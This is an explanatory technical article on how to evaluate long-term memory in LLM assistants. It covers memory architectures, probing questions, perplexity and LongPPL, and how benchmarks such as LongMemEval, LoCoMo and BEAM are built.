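# Testing whether language-model memory systems retain and recall facts about a user

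## What a memory system does and what a test has to show

Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones. The memory system is the part of the software that makes this possible. A user who mentions a food allergy in January may reasonably expect the assistant to take it into account in June. A test of the memory system checks whether the assistant has kept the facts about the user correctly and recalls them when they matter.

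A session is one continuous conversation between a user and the assistant, and the user's history is all of their sessions up to the test. A user-specific fact is something true of the user that the model could learn only from that history, such as the user's address. The capital of Portugal does not qualify, because the model learned it in training.

Language models need a memory system because they ordinarily retain nothing from an exchange. A model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation, but its parameters, the numbers set by training, ordinarily stay the same. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says the interface to Claude is "stateless" by default, so the programmer sends the full conversation again with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes that company's text generation requests in the same way. Within a single chat, the application resends the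 earlier messages, so the user doesn't notice. In a new chat, the model has no information from earlier chats unless other software supplies it.

### Four kinds of memory system

The simplest method is to put the full history in the prompt, so that no facts are lost in note-taking. But every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and the system has to discard earlier material once the history outgrows it (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026, *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*). Accuracy tends to drop well before that. *MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same evidence twice, once directly before the question and once scattered through about 61,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated conversation. Six of the seven did worse when the evidence was scattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic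 has since retired from its own platforms, fell from 91.6% to 79.0%.

A running summary is much shorter. A language model rewrites an account of the user from time to time, and the assistant adds the latest version to each new prompt. The assistant cannot later use anything the summary leaves out. Claude's older memory feature works this way and refreshes its summary every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. ChatGPT has moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many past chats and revises entries such as "You're going to Singapore in July" once the trip is over.

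A system with a searchable store saves records and searches them when a question arrives. The records may be single messages, whole sessions or short extracted facts, and the choice can affect accuracy considerably. With the same search method and the same model writing the answers, Hao and colleagues measured 84.5% accuracy when the records were sessions and 61.8% when they were single turns. The model that writes the answer from what the memory system supplies is called the reader. *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko, 2026) also uses this term.

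The fourth kind keeps a state inside the model, either by changing its parameters or by saving some of its internal activations. Such a state can be compact, but it is hard to inspect, edit or trace back to anything the user said, as *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) notes. According to Hu and colleagues, memory stored in parameters is found largely in academic research. The one parameter-updating method that Hao and colleagues tried answered 16.2% of their questions correctly, but a single method's score is weak evidence about the whole family.

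Products combine these mechanisms. Claude now saves individual topics as the user chats, and on paid plans it can also search old conversations. Asking whether Claude remembers something therefore means asking about two mechanisms with different weak points.

### From a remark to a response

Maya, an invented user, has forty sessions with an assistant in the first half of 2026. In session 3, on 12 January, she mentions a peanut allergy while asking about snacks for a flight. In session 9, on 2 February, she says she lives in Leeds. In session 31, on 18 May, she mentions she has started a job in Porto. In session 40, on 29 June, she asks for a dinner suggestion.

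The system has to record the allergy before the allergy can influence the dinner. Maya mentioned it in passing while talking about a flight, and systems can miss details given this way. In *LONGMEMEVAL*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people chat with two commercial assistants over a few sessions in August 2024. One of the assistants, Coze, often failed to record details that the user had given indirectly.

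Then the system has to write the fact down correctly. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who used to dislike parrots and now likes them, but whose stored record reads "Dislikes parrots". Settings also affect what is stored. Anthropic explains that Claude does not save health topics to its memory by default, so unless Maya has changed that setting, her allergy never becomes a saved memory, though a search of her old chats might still find it. An evaluator who overlooks this will report a deliberate privacy rule as a memory failure.

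The third step is to keep the record, or update it when the facts change. A system can overwrite too much or too little. In the same 2024 trial by Wu and colleagues, ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial information as the chats went on. A system that never overwrites would still place Maya in Leeds after she had moved.

Retrieval comes fourth, and it is difficult here because "dinner" and "peanut allergy" have no words in common. This is a common problem. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko looked at questions about real people's conversations that take several messages to answer, and found that 63% of the supporting messages shared no content word with the question. Searching by meaning can help, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right messages.

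Finally the reader has to use what it receives. It may have the allergy in its prompt and still propose satay with peanut sauce.

Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026) measured part of this chain in *PRAGMA*. They wrote year-long synthetic histories, marked the sessions that contain what a good response to each request needs (the evidence), and tracked that evidence through three memory systems. The figures below come from the requests in which a user proposes something that conflicts with how their preferences have developed.

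| System | Evidence preserved in the store | Of that, retrieved | Of that, reflected in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (keeps the raw conversation) | 99.1% | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Mem0 (rewrites it into short records) | 77.5% | 20.1% | 81.2% |
| SimpleMem (compresses it) | 58.1% | 31.0% | 72.5% |

Multiplying across a row suggests that roughly 31% of the evidence survives in A-MEM and roughly 13% in each of the others. A small language model made the underlying judgments, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the pattern is still informative. A-MEM stored almost all of the evidence but then failed to find half of it, while Mem0 retrieved very little but its reader made better use of what it retrieved.

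Some kinds of memory system don't have all five steps. A system that puts the full history in the prompt doesn't write or update anything, and the model has to find the relevant passage and use it in a single pass. A system that keeps a state inside the model may well have the steps, but nobody can observe them separately.

### The test instance

Wu and colleagues define one test item as a 4-tuple

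$$(\mathbf{S},\, q,\, t_q,\, a), \qquad \mathbf{S} = [(t_1, S_1), (t_2, S_2), \ldots, (t_N, S_N)], \qquad t_q > t_N.$$

Each $S_i$ is a session and $t_i$ is its date, $q$ is the question and $t_q$ is its date, and $a$ is the expected answer. The evaluator feeds the sessions to the system one at a time, in order, and asks the question only at the end, because a system given the question in advance could store just the one relevant sentence. The expected answer is a short phrase if the question has one. For an open request, it is a description of what a good response would contain.

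Evaluators who also want to study retrieval need a fifth element, a list of the sessions or turns that hold the evidence for $q$. The correct answer can also depend on the question's date. The answer to "Where do I live?" is Leeds on 1 March, but probably not by 29 June. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) first assigns every fact an interval during which it is true and then writes the conversations, so the intervals determine the correct answer for a given date.

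Maya's history yields four different tests. All four questions come on 29 June, in session 40.

| Maya's question | What it tests | Evidence | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What food am I allergic to? | Recall | Session 3 | Peanuts |
| Which city do I live in now? | Knowledge update | Sessions 9 and 31 | Porto, or Porto with some doubt |
| What is my dog's name? | Abstention | None | Maya has never mentioned a dog |
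| What should I have for dinner tonight? | Unprompted use | Session 3; also 31 if the answer names restaurants | Something without peanuts, in the right city |

In the second row, Maya never said that she had moved. She might work for the Porto firm from her flat in Leeds, so a careful assistant could answer that she was living in Leeds in February, has since taken a job in Porto, and may have moved. An answer key that accepts only "Porto" would mark that answer wrong. Before running the test, the evaluator has to decide whether to accept the cautious answer or add a plainer statement of where she lives to the history.

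Abstention means declining to answer because the history does not contain the answer. The dog question is a trick question like those Wu and colleagues use, because it presupposes something the user never mentioned.

The dinner request is the only one of the four in which Maya does not ask about the fact she needs. It is also the hardest to mark, because most dinners contain no peanuts and an assistant with no memory would often pass. Success in the first row is also weak evidence of success in the last. In *MemUse* (2026), one system gave the right fact for 78.8% of items when asked directly but used those same facts in conversation 7.9% of the time.

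### What each family of measures can observe

Researchers have three usual ways of scoring all this, and the three differ in how many of the five steps they bring into view.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values for better prediction. An evaluator can compare how well the model predicts Maya's later conversations with and without access to her history. Any improvement is the combined effect of every step from noticing a fact to using it, and the evaluator cannot separate the steps from the score alone. The test also does not require the model to answer anything. Wu and colleagues report that early research on long-term dialogue relied on language-modelling scores of this general type, and that later work turned to question answering to measure memory accuracy more precisely.

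The second family puts probing questions, direct questions such as the first three in the table, after a long history. It too observes only the end of the chain. Chen and colleagues write the chain out as

$$\hat{M} = U(E(D)), \qquad \hat{R} = R(\hat{M}, q), \qquad \hat{y} = A(\hat{R}, q),$$

where $D$ is the dialogue, $E$ extracts facts from it, $U$ updates the stored memory $\hat{M}$, $R$ retrieves the records $\hat{R}$ for question $q$, and $A$ is the reader, whose answer is $\hat{y}$. (Their $E$ covers both noticing and writing.) Accuracy is the share of questions for which $\hat{y}$ matches the answer key. A mistake in any of the four functions produces the same wrong answer, and so the same zero.

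Correct answers can also mislead, as Hao and colleagues argue. A system that stores both "lives in Leeds" and "lives in Porto" as current will sometimes give the right answer, "Porto", by luck. A direct question such as "What food am I allergic to?" also gives the system a cue that the dinner request leaves out.

Retrieval-augmented question answering, the third family, searches a store and then passes the results to a reader model, which answers the question. If the system exposes its search results, the evaluator can score them separately from the answer, which separates the fourth step from the fifth. Recall@k is the share of the evidence that appears among the first k retrieved items, and answer accuracy shows how well the reader model used those items.

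It does not separate the fourth from the earlier ones. If session 3 is missing from the results, the search may have failed, or the system may never have saved the allergy. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of scoring memory systems as complete pipelines for this reason. Reading the store directly settles most such cases, though a missing record looks the same whether the system overlooked the fact or chose not to save it. If a memory system has no store, this family has nothing to inspect.

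### Choosing the claim

The evaluator therefore has to decide exactly what claim to test before choosing any of these measures. A test could disprove "The assistant answers direct questions about facts stated up to six months ago", whereas "The assistant has good memory" is too vague to disprove. The specific claim also settles much of the design. "Direct questions" calls for probing questions and excludes the dinner request. "Facts stated" excludes Maya's home in Porto, which she only implied. "Up to six months" requires a history that goes back that far, with some of the evidence near its beginning. Maya stated her allergy 24 weeks before session 40, so it falls just within the limit.

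OpenAI evaluates ChatGPT's memory against three aims: carrying useful context forward, following preferences and constraints, and staying current as time passes. An assistant can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A test's time span is easily left vague, but it can change the result. Spencer compared several memory systems on the synthetic histories of six users, at three weeks and again at nine. At three weeks, a curated summary of fixed size led the memory designs in the main comparison, with 94.2%. By week nine, its accuracy on the earliest material had dropped from 96.3% to 72.2% because newer material had pushed the old out. A store that links facts in a graph and records who stated each one had overtaken it. Six synthetic users is a small sample, but someone choosing a system for Maya from a three-week test could easily have picked one that would have lost the record of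 her allergy by June.

A claim about safety would need a different test again. If the developer claims that the assistant never suggests food the user has said they cannot eat, asking the assistant what Maya is allergic to provides almost no evidence. The evaluator needs to give it many dinner requests, most of them for dishes that normally contain peanuts.

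## Perplexity on long texts: how to compute it and what it misses

Perplexity takes the least work of the three measures. An evaluator needs only a long text and the probability that the model gives to each token in it, not questions, an answer key or marking. Developers who build memory into the model itself still use perplexity as a main measure. However, it reveals less about any single fact than the other two measures do.

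A language model processes a text token by token, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the average loss, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/12 would have a perplexity of 12, and a model that predicted the text perfectly would have a perplexity of 1. Some papers report loss and others perplexity; an extra 0.01 nats of loss raises perplexity by about 1%. The average is taken over tokens, so perplexities are not directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently.

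### Measuring memory on books and papers

The text has to be long enough for its end to depend on its beginning. If a novel names a character's sister in chapter one, a model that has retained the name will predict it better in chapter thirty. Two common choices are PG-19, a collection of full-length books, and Proof-Pile, a collection of mathematical texts.

*Towards Compressive and Scalable Recurrent Memory* (Song, Kai and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. It keeps only documents longer than 32,768 tokens, cuts them into pieces of that length and processes each piece in blocks of 2,048 tokens. Its method, Elastic Memory, compresses all the earlier blocks into a fixed-size state and reconstructs a short summary from it for the next block. The model therefore has direct access to the current block but only compressed access to earlier ones.

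Scoring each block separately would penalise its first tokens, because the model would see nothing before them. Evaluators therefore usually slide a window along the text in overlapping steps and count the loss only on the tokens that are new at each step. In a memory test, the window has to be shorter than the distance between the tokens being scored and the information needed to predict them. Otherwise the model can read that information directly, without using the memory.

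The evaluator then compares the score with memory to the score without it. Song and colleagues found that memory lowered perplexity in a 100-million-parameter model from 11.23 to 10.65 on PG-19 and from 3.32 to 2.92 on Proof-Pile. They trained the model without memory separately, from scratch on the same data, so the difference includes any effect the memory had on training. Switching the memory off inside one trained model avoids that problem, but a model that has learned to rely on its memory may do worse without it than a model that never had one.

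A single average also doesn't show where in the text the improvement occurs. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) therefore plotted the loss at each token position. The loss at position $t$ is the loss for predicting token $t$ from everything before it, averaged over many texts. If a model benefits from older text, its curve should keep falling as $t$ grows. A curve that levels off after 8,000 tokens suggests that the model gains little from text further back than that.

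Alselwi, Suleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Memory-Augmented Retrieval for Long Context Modeling*, focused on the distant past more simply, by scoring only the last 2,048 tokens of each text. They motivate their system, KGERMAR, with a 50-message support chat in which the customer complains at message 47 of "that same error from the beginning", and the assistant has to connect this with a printer mentioned in message 1. Yet their primary measure was perplexity on PG-19, Proof-Pile and WikiText-103, which consists of encyclopedia articles. On WikiText-103, at 16,000 tokens, KGERMAR reached a perplexity of 7.14, compared with 7.80 for their earlier system. That is a solid improvement in predicting encyclopedia text, but it doesn't establish that KGERMAR would connect the customer's complaint with the printer.

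The test can also use conversations instead of books. Early researchers of multi-session chat gave a model the previous sessions between two people and measured how well it predicted the next reply one of them actually wrote. This is closer to the intended use, but anyone could guess most of a reply like "That sounds lovely, have a great trip!" without the earlier sessions. A history also improves prediction in ways unrelated to facts about the user. After forty sessions with Maya, a model could have picked up her spelling, habitual phrases and usual topics. Its perplexity on her next message would fall even if it had lost the fact that she has an allergy.

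### How a lost fact disappears into the average

Suppose that a text has 10,000 tokens and that ten of them carry a remembered fact. While the memory works, the model gives each of the ten a probability of 0.9. Then the memory loses the fact and the probability drops to 0.01. The loss on each of these tokens rises by $\ln(0.9/0.01) = \ln 90 \approx 4.50$ nats, but the average rises by only

$$\frac{10}{10{,}000} \times 4.50 = 0.0045 \text{ nats}, \qquad 12.00 \times e^{0.0045} \approx 12.05.$$

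A perplexity of 12.00 has become 12.05. On the ten tokens alone, it has gone from 1.1 to 100.

In principle, a careful evaluator could detect the change. In one comparison, Tandon and colleagues treat a difference of about 0.001 nats as the threshold for significance. But they found that switching to a newer tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, changed the gap between two of their models by about 0.01, more than twice the effect of losing the fact. Someone who saw a perplexity of 12.05 instead of 12.00 would therefore have no particular reason to suspect the memory.

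This is partly a mathematical problem, so better models won't necessarily remove it. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied transformers with the usual kinds of position encoding on the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. They proved that if a model copies some endlessly extendable string correctly and with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though its perplexity on them approaches 1, the best possible score, as they get longer. They compared a long run of zeros with the same run ending in a 1. The model keeps writing zeros and gets the last digit wrong, but perplexity averages the penalty for that digit over the whole string. They observed the same trend, with some noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

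Averaging can also lead a developer to choose the wrong design. Song and colleagues tried two ways of reading from the compressed state. One samples the past evenly, and the other samples text more sparsely the older it is. When they switched a model trained with even sampling to recency-weighted sampling without retraining it, overall perplexity on PG-19 improved slightly, from 10.69 to 10.66, but perplexity on the tokens that depend on distant text worsened from 8.65 to 8.97. Most tokens depend on what came just before, so favouring recent text helps the average. A developer choosing a memory for Maya by overall perplexity would therefore prefer the setting that samples text from January more sparsely.

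### Lower loss without recall

The most striking case comes from Tandon and colleagues. Their method, TTT-E2E, is a form of test-time training, in which the model keeps learning as it reads. The model can directly access only about the last 8,000 tokens. After about every 1,000 tokens, it adjusts some of its parameters to predict those tokens better, and it retains older text only through these adjustments. They compared it mainly with a full-attention model, which can draw directly on every earlier token. Both models had 3 billion parameters, and the test texts were books of up to 128,000 tokens.

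TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every position. Judged by perplexity, it had the better memory. The researchers then hid a short string in a long passage and tested whether each model could retrieve it. These are the scores at 128,000 tokens, where 1.00 is perfect:

| Model | Passkey | Number | Long random identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| TTT-E2E | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
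| 8,000-token window, no learning while reading | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row, learning while reading took this simple windowed design from the worst loss in the comparison to the best, but retrieval did not improve at all. The retrieval scores are also close to 8/128, or 0.06, which is the share of the text that fits in the window. TTT-E2E scored between 0.10 and 0.16 at 64,000 tokens, and between 0.24 and 0.28 at 32,000. This is roughly what we would expect if the hidden strings were spread evenly through the text and the model found only those within its window.

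Most of TTT-E2E's advantage in loss over full attention was on the earlier tokens. It was already present in the first 1,000, before the model had made any adjustments, so the advantage there can't come from memory. Tandon and colleagues suggest that TTT-E2E's starting parameters only have to suit the text immediately ahead, which is easier than suiting a whole book. Further on, the adjustments clearly did carry information forward, since TTT-E2E kept its lead over the plain windowed model, but that information was probably closer to the gist of the book than to its details.

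The method's developers never meant it to recall every detail, and a random string is about the worst material for a memory that compresses, because it is unrelated to the surrounding text and never comes up again. Maya's allergy might come up several times, giving the model more chances to learn it. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a memory of this kind would forget the allergy, but it does show that a low loss isn't evidence that the model remembers it.

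### Does perplexity predict long-context ability at all?

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, note that many developers have claimed context windows of 32,000 tokens or far more based on low perplexity. Models often cannot use all the context they accept, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) discuss in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*. Fang and colleagues compared the perplexity of nine open models on government reports with their scores on three sets of long-context tasks. If perplexity predicted these scores well, the correlations would be near −1, because models with lower perplexity would score higher. They were −0.11, 0.31 and 0.33.

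That comparison makes perplexity look a little less useful than it is. The nine models came from different developers and did not all divide text into tokens in the same way, so their perplexities were not strictly comparable. A developer of a memory system usually needs to know only which of several memories works best when added to the same model.

Perplexity is better suited to comparing memory systems that share a base model. Alselwi and colleagues compared three memory designs built around OpenLLaMA-3B. On encyclopedia articles at 1,000 tokens, KGERMAR had a perplexity of 7.74, their earlier system 8.42 and MemLong 8.53. The systems with lower perplexity also had higher average accuracy on five text-classification tasks with four worked examples in the prompt: 78.6%, 76.1% and 69.8%, respectively. Song and colleagues found that perplexity fell each time they enlarged the memory of one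 design, both on Proof-Pile as a whole and on the tokens that depend on distant text.

This evidence has limits. On PG-19 at 16,000 tokens, MemLong had the lowest perplexity of the three, so the agreement depends on which text the evaluator chooses. The classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive, don't require recall of a distant fact. TTT-E2E and its windowed baseline were also variants of one design, yet their retrieval scores stayed close while their losses diverged. Perplexity is probably a fair guide to whether an added memory has any effect, but it is a poor guide to what the memory holds.

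### Scoring only the tokens that need the past

Fang and colleagues argue that averaging causes the problem, and that loss is informative when measured on the right tokens. They first tested this on a task where the right tokens are known. The model receives a long list of records, each identified by a word label such as "tender-clause", and has to repeat the value from one of them. They calculated perplexity separately for the value and for the boilerplate that makes up the rest of the response.

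| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Accuracy | Perplexity, answer tokens | Perplexity, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 2,000 | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B | 28,000 | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B | 2,000 | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B | 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

As the prompt got longer, both models lost more than half of their accuracy. Perplexity rose clearly on the answer tokens but hardly changed on the other tokens.

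Ordinary text has no marked answers, so they devised LongPPL, which selects the tokens automatically. A second model, the evaluator model, predicts each token twice, once from the full preceding text $l_i$ and once from only a short stretch before the token, $s_i$ (4,096 tokens in the main experiment). The procedure keeps token $x_i$ if

$$\log P(x_i \mid l_i) - \log P(x_i \mid s_i) > 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \log P(x_i \mid l_i) > -2.$$

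The first condition requires the full text to make the token at least $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable as the short stretch does. The second requires the token's probability given the full text to be above $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. LongPPL is the perplexity of the model under test on the tokens that meet both conditions, computed with the full text available.

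Its correlations with the three sets of tasks were −0.96, −0.86 and −0.84, much stronger than plain perplexity's. Microsoft's Phi-3-small had the worst plain perplexity of the nine models, 5.42 against 4.13 for CLEX-7B, but on the selected tokens it scored 2.98, well ahead of CLEX-7B's 3.70. With only nine models, though, a correlation of −0.84 is compatible, by the usual approximation, with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to −0.97.

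Without the second selection condition, the correlation nearly vanished. The evaluator also has to be a different model from the one under test. When Fang and colleagues let each model select its own tokens, eight of the nine scored between 1.64 and 1.75, presumably because each chose tokens it already predicted well.

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, provide some independent support. They removed the position encoding from certain layers of a small model, which left its ordinary loss nearly unchanged but lowered its LongPPL substantially. In a version with 0.66 billion parameters, the average score on tasks like finding a hidden string rose from 65.9 to 82.3. LongPPL had registered an improvement that ordinary loss missed. (They measured ordinary loss on web pages of about 500 tokens on average, so it had little chance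 to register anything about long texts.)

They also ran into LongPPL's main weakness, which is that its score can depend on very few tokens. Their government reports averaged 13,317 tokens, of which only 78, about 0.6%, passed the selection. When a document had fewer than ten such tokens, the score was often unstable and occasionally enormous, so they excluded those documents, 1,102 out of 10,000.

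When few tokens are selected, one badly predicted token can greatly raise the perplexity. Suppose a model gives every selected token a probability of 0.9 except for one, to which it gives one in a million. The perplexity is 1.3 with 78 selected tokens, 4.4 with ten, and 107 with three. A single conversation with Maya may well contain only three tokens that depend on something she said months ago.

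### Adapting the idea to facts about a user

An evaluator who wants to know about Maya's allergy doesn't need the automatic selection, because the answer tokens are known in advance. It is enough to take a question $q$ and its correct answer $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, and to compare the probability of that answer with and without $M$, whatever the memory system supplies:

$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big[\log P(a_j \mid M, q, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1}) - \log P(a_j \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{j-1})\Big].$$

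If the memory is a state inside the model, the evaluator runs the model once with Maya's state and once with a blank one. If the memory is a store, $M$ is the set of retrieved records in the prompt. The method therefore works for any kind of memory system, as long as the evaluator can get probabilities from the reader.

The gain $G$ can understate recall when the answer is easy to guess. Peanut allergy is common, so a model with no information about Maya might already give "peanuts" a probability of 0.15. If memory raises this to 0.9, the gain is $\ln 6$, or 1.8 nats, which is below Fang and colleagues' threshold of 2. An allergy to lupin might have a starting probability of perhaps 0.0005, and raising that to 0.9 would give a gain of 7.5 nats, so unusual facts make better test items.

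The model can also show a large gain and still answer wrongly. Raising the probability of "lupin" from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a gain of 4.6 nats, but the model would still nearly always say something else. The evaluator should therefore report the probability with memory alongside the gain, for the same reason that LongPPL has two conditions. Scoring a few false answers, such as "shellfish", also helps, because Maya's history may only have made the model more likely to name allergens. In that case, the false answers will gain as well.

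For long answers, the calculation supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, so a model that would never have begun the answer correctly still gets credit for finishing it. If a tokenizer splits "peanuts" into "pea" and "nuts", the second token is nearly certain once the first is in place. The formula therefore adds up the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, because a per-token average would make a failure on the first one look milder than it is.

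Even on the right tokens, a model that makes fewer mistakes can have a higher perplexity. Veličković and colleagues analyse a model that chooses between two options, always with the same confidence. Suppose one such model is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8, and another is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99. The second makes fewer mistakes, but its average loss is 0.70 nats against 0.50 for the first, because confident mistakes are penalised heavily. An evaluator may want that penalty when testing an assistant that might suggest a dangerous meal, but average loss does not measure the share of facts recalled.

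When each question has only a few answer tokens, the instability that Qiao and colleagues found returns. The evaluator should pool many facts from many users and report the median gain or the share of facts that pass a threshold, so that one very improbable token doesn't dominate the result.

Outside evaluators cannot make these measurements on most commercial assistants. They need the probability of an answer they supply, but applications like ChatGPT and Claude return only the text the model generates. Some APIs report probabilities for generated tokens, but if the model writes "shellfish", these may not include the probability of "peanuts". The API may also lack the memory the evaluator wants to test, because products often add it in the application, outside the model. Many current models also reason before they answer, so the probability of "peanuts" depends on reasoning that varies from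 run to run and that the company may not disclose. The developer can make these measurements internally, and anyone can make them with an open model as the reader. Outside evaluators of a closed assistant usually have to ask it questions and grade the replies.

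## Building the history and the questions

Evaluators need to know which facts a chat history contains and which of them are still true at the end. Nobody would know this for certain about half a year of someone's real chats, so most evaluators construct the history themselves and use language models to write most of the text.

### How LongMemEval was made

LongMemEval is a useful case to follow in detail, because Wu and colleagues documented every step and many later researchers have used the result.

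They began with a list of 164 user attributes, things an assistant might plausibly learn about someone, from occupation and snacking habits to aquarium keeping. The attributes fall into five categories: demographic information, lifestyle, situational context, life events and belongings. For each attribute, the open model Llama 3 70B wrote a long paragraph about an imaginary user's recent experiences.

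Language models then proposed questions and answers based on these paragraphs, but most were poor. Human experts filtered about 1,000 candidates for each type of question, then kept and rewrote roughly 5%. The experts also split each answer into evidence statements, the separate facts it depends on. If Maya asks "How many cookbooks have I bought this year?" and the answer is three, there are three evidence statements, one for each purchase.

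Each evidence statement then got its own session, in which one language model played the user and another the assistant. The simulated user was told to ask for help with some task and reveal the fact along the way. For example, it might ask about insurance for a car it bought last month, rather than simply announce the purchase. It was also told to write messages of one or two plain sentences, with no thanks or enthusiasm, since real users often write no more than that. Annotators read all of these sessions and edited about 70% of them. They checked that the session contained the intended fact and no other evidence for the same question, and that dates were worded the way people say them in speech. They also recorded where in the session the evidence appeared, for scoring retrieval.

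The last step was to surround the evidence with unrelated sessions. Half of this filler came from simulated chats about other attributes, a quarter from ShareGPT (chats that ChatGPT users had shared), and a quarter from UltraChat (machine-written chats). A program shuffles the sessions, puts the evidence sessions in the right order where order matters, and gives each session a date. Because the filler is separate from the evidence, the history can be as long as the evaluator likes. The history for each question has about 115,000 tokens (around 50 sessions) in one standard version and about 1.5 million tokens (500 sessions) in the other.

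Each of the 500 questions has its own history, so a system has to process about 57 million tokens to complete the shorter version of the test and 750 million to complete the longer one.

Unless a question requires particular dates, the program picks the dates in a history at random from May 2023, so many of the histories cover only a few weeks. An evaluator therefore can't use LongMemEval's standard histories to show that an assistant remembers facts for up to six months, however many tokens they contain.

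### The seven question types

The examples below add a few details to Maya's history, including a plain statement that she has moved to Porto. As before, she asks her questions on 29 June.

| Type | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single session, user | What food am I allergic to? | Peanuts |
| Single session, assistant | Which snack did you suggest for my flight? | Roasted chickpeas |
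| Single session, preference | What should I cook tonight? | A dish that fits the tastes she has described |
| Multi-session | How many cookbooks have I bought this year? | Three |
| Knowledge update | Which city do I live in now? | Porto |
| Temporal reasoning | How many weeks ago did I tell you about my new job? | Six |
| Abstention | What is my dog's name? | She has never mentioned a dog |

The second type tests whether the system remembers what the assistant said. Some products don't store this. When Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and Coze in 2024, they left this type out because neither product remembered anything the assistant had said.

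Thirty questions test abstention by adding false premises to questions of the other types. They make up only 6% of the total, so a system that invents an answer to every one of them loses just six percentage points overall. The separate score for this category is a better measure of how often a system invents answers.

### Two earlier sets

Early sets of probing questions were much smaller. In *MemoryBank*, Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT play 15 virtual users with different personalities and produce ten days of conversations, with at least two topics a day. They then wrote 194 questions by hand, half in English and half in Chinese.

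Their published example shows how hard it is to write a good question. On 3 May, a user called Gary asks how to relieve stress, and the assistant suggests exercise, music, reading and talking to friends. A week later, Gary asks which methods it recommended. All three versions of their chatbot answered correctly, but a model with no memory could easily have produced the same list, because almost anyone would suggest those methods. An unusual recommendation, such as bell-ringing, would have made a better test.

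*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of conversations between pairs of simulated people rather than between a user and an assistant. Each person has a persona and a timeline of causally connected life events, and the two can send each other pictures. Human annotators edited the conversations to make them consistent with the timelines.

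Published descriptions of the dataset's size differ. Wu and colleagues mention 50 conversations, and Snap Research's project page, which shares the dataset's name, gives an average of 9,000 tokens per conversation. According to *AMA* (2026), the released set that researchers now use has ten conversations, averaging 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens each.

LoCoMo has far more questions per conversation than LongMemEval. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) counts 1,986, or nearly 200 for each conversation. Most researchers who report LoCoMo scores use only 1,540 of them: 841 that need one piece of evidence, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that also draw on general knowledge. They leave out the 446 adversarial questions, which are meant to trick the system into a false answer. Two systems with the same score on the 1,540 could therefore differ greatly in how often they make things up.

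The remaining questions are also less demanding than "very long-term" suggests. *Back to Basics* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the great majority of LoCoMo questions need evidence from only one session. Most LongMemEval questions need more than one, and some need six. However, the evidence in LoCoMo is hard to find within a session. About 62% of the turns in the relevant sessions shared no words with the correct answer.

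Researchers still use LoCoMo regularly, despite its age and size. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (October 2026) uses it to test whether a method works on conversations unlike those in its training data.

### Histories of up to ten million tokens

In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) object to lengthening a history by joining short sessions from different users, because the subject changes abruptly between sessions and the evidence is easy to pick out. The objection applies to part of LongMemEval's filler. If one of Maya's forty sessions is about snacks and the rest are strangers' chats about Python and Roman history, a system only has to find the session about food. In a real history, Maya would probably have talked about food in a dozen sessions.

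BEAM has 100 conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens, and each follows a single user. A language model first writes a plan from a subject, a user profile, a list of the user's relatives and friends, and a timeline. The plan is divided into stages, each made up of short dated points. A second pass adds points designed to create contradictions, changes of fact and standing instructions, because the first plans didn't contain enough of them. Other prompts then turn the points into user messages and assistant replies. Two small modules check whether the assistant has asked something that needs a reply and whether the user would naturally ask a follow-up question. One plan isn't enough for 10 million tokens, so the longest conversations use ten linked plans, each written with a summary of the earlier ones and an outline of what comes next.

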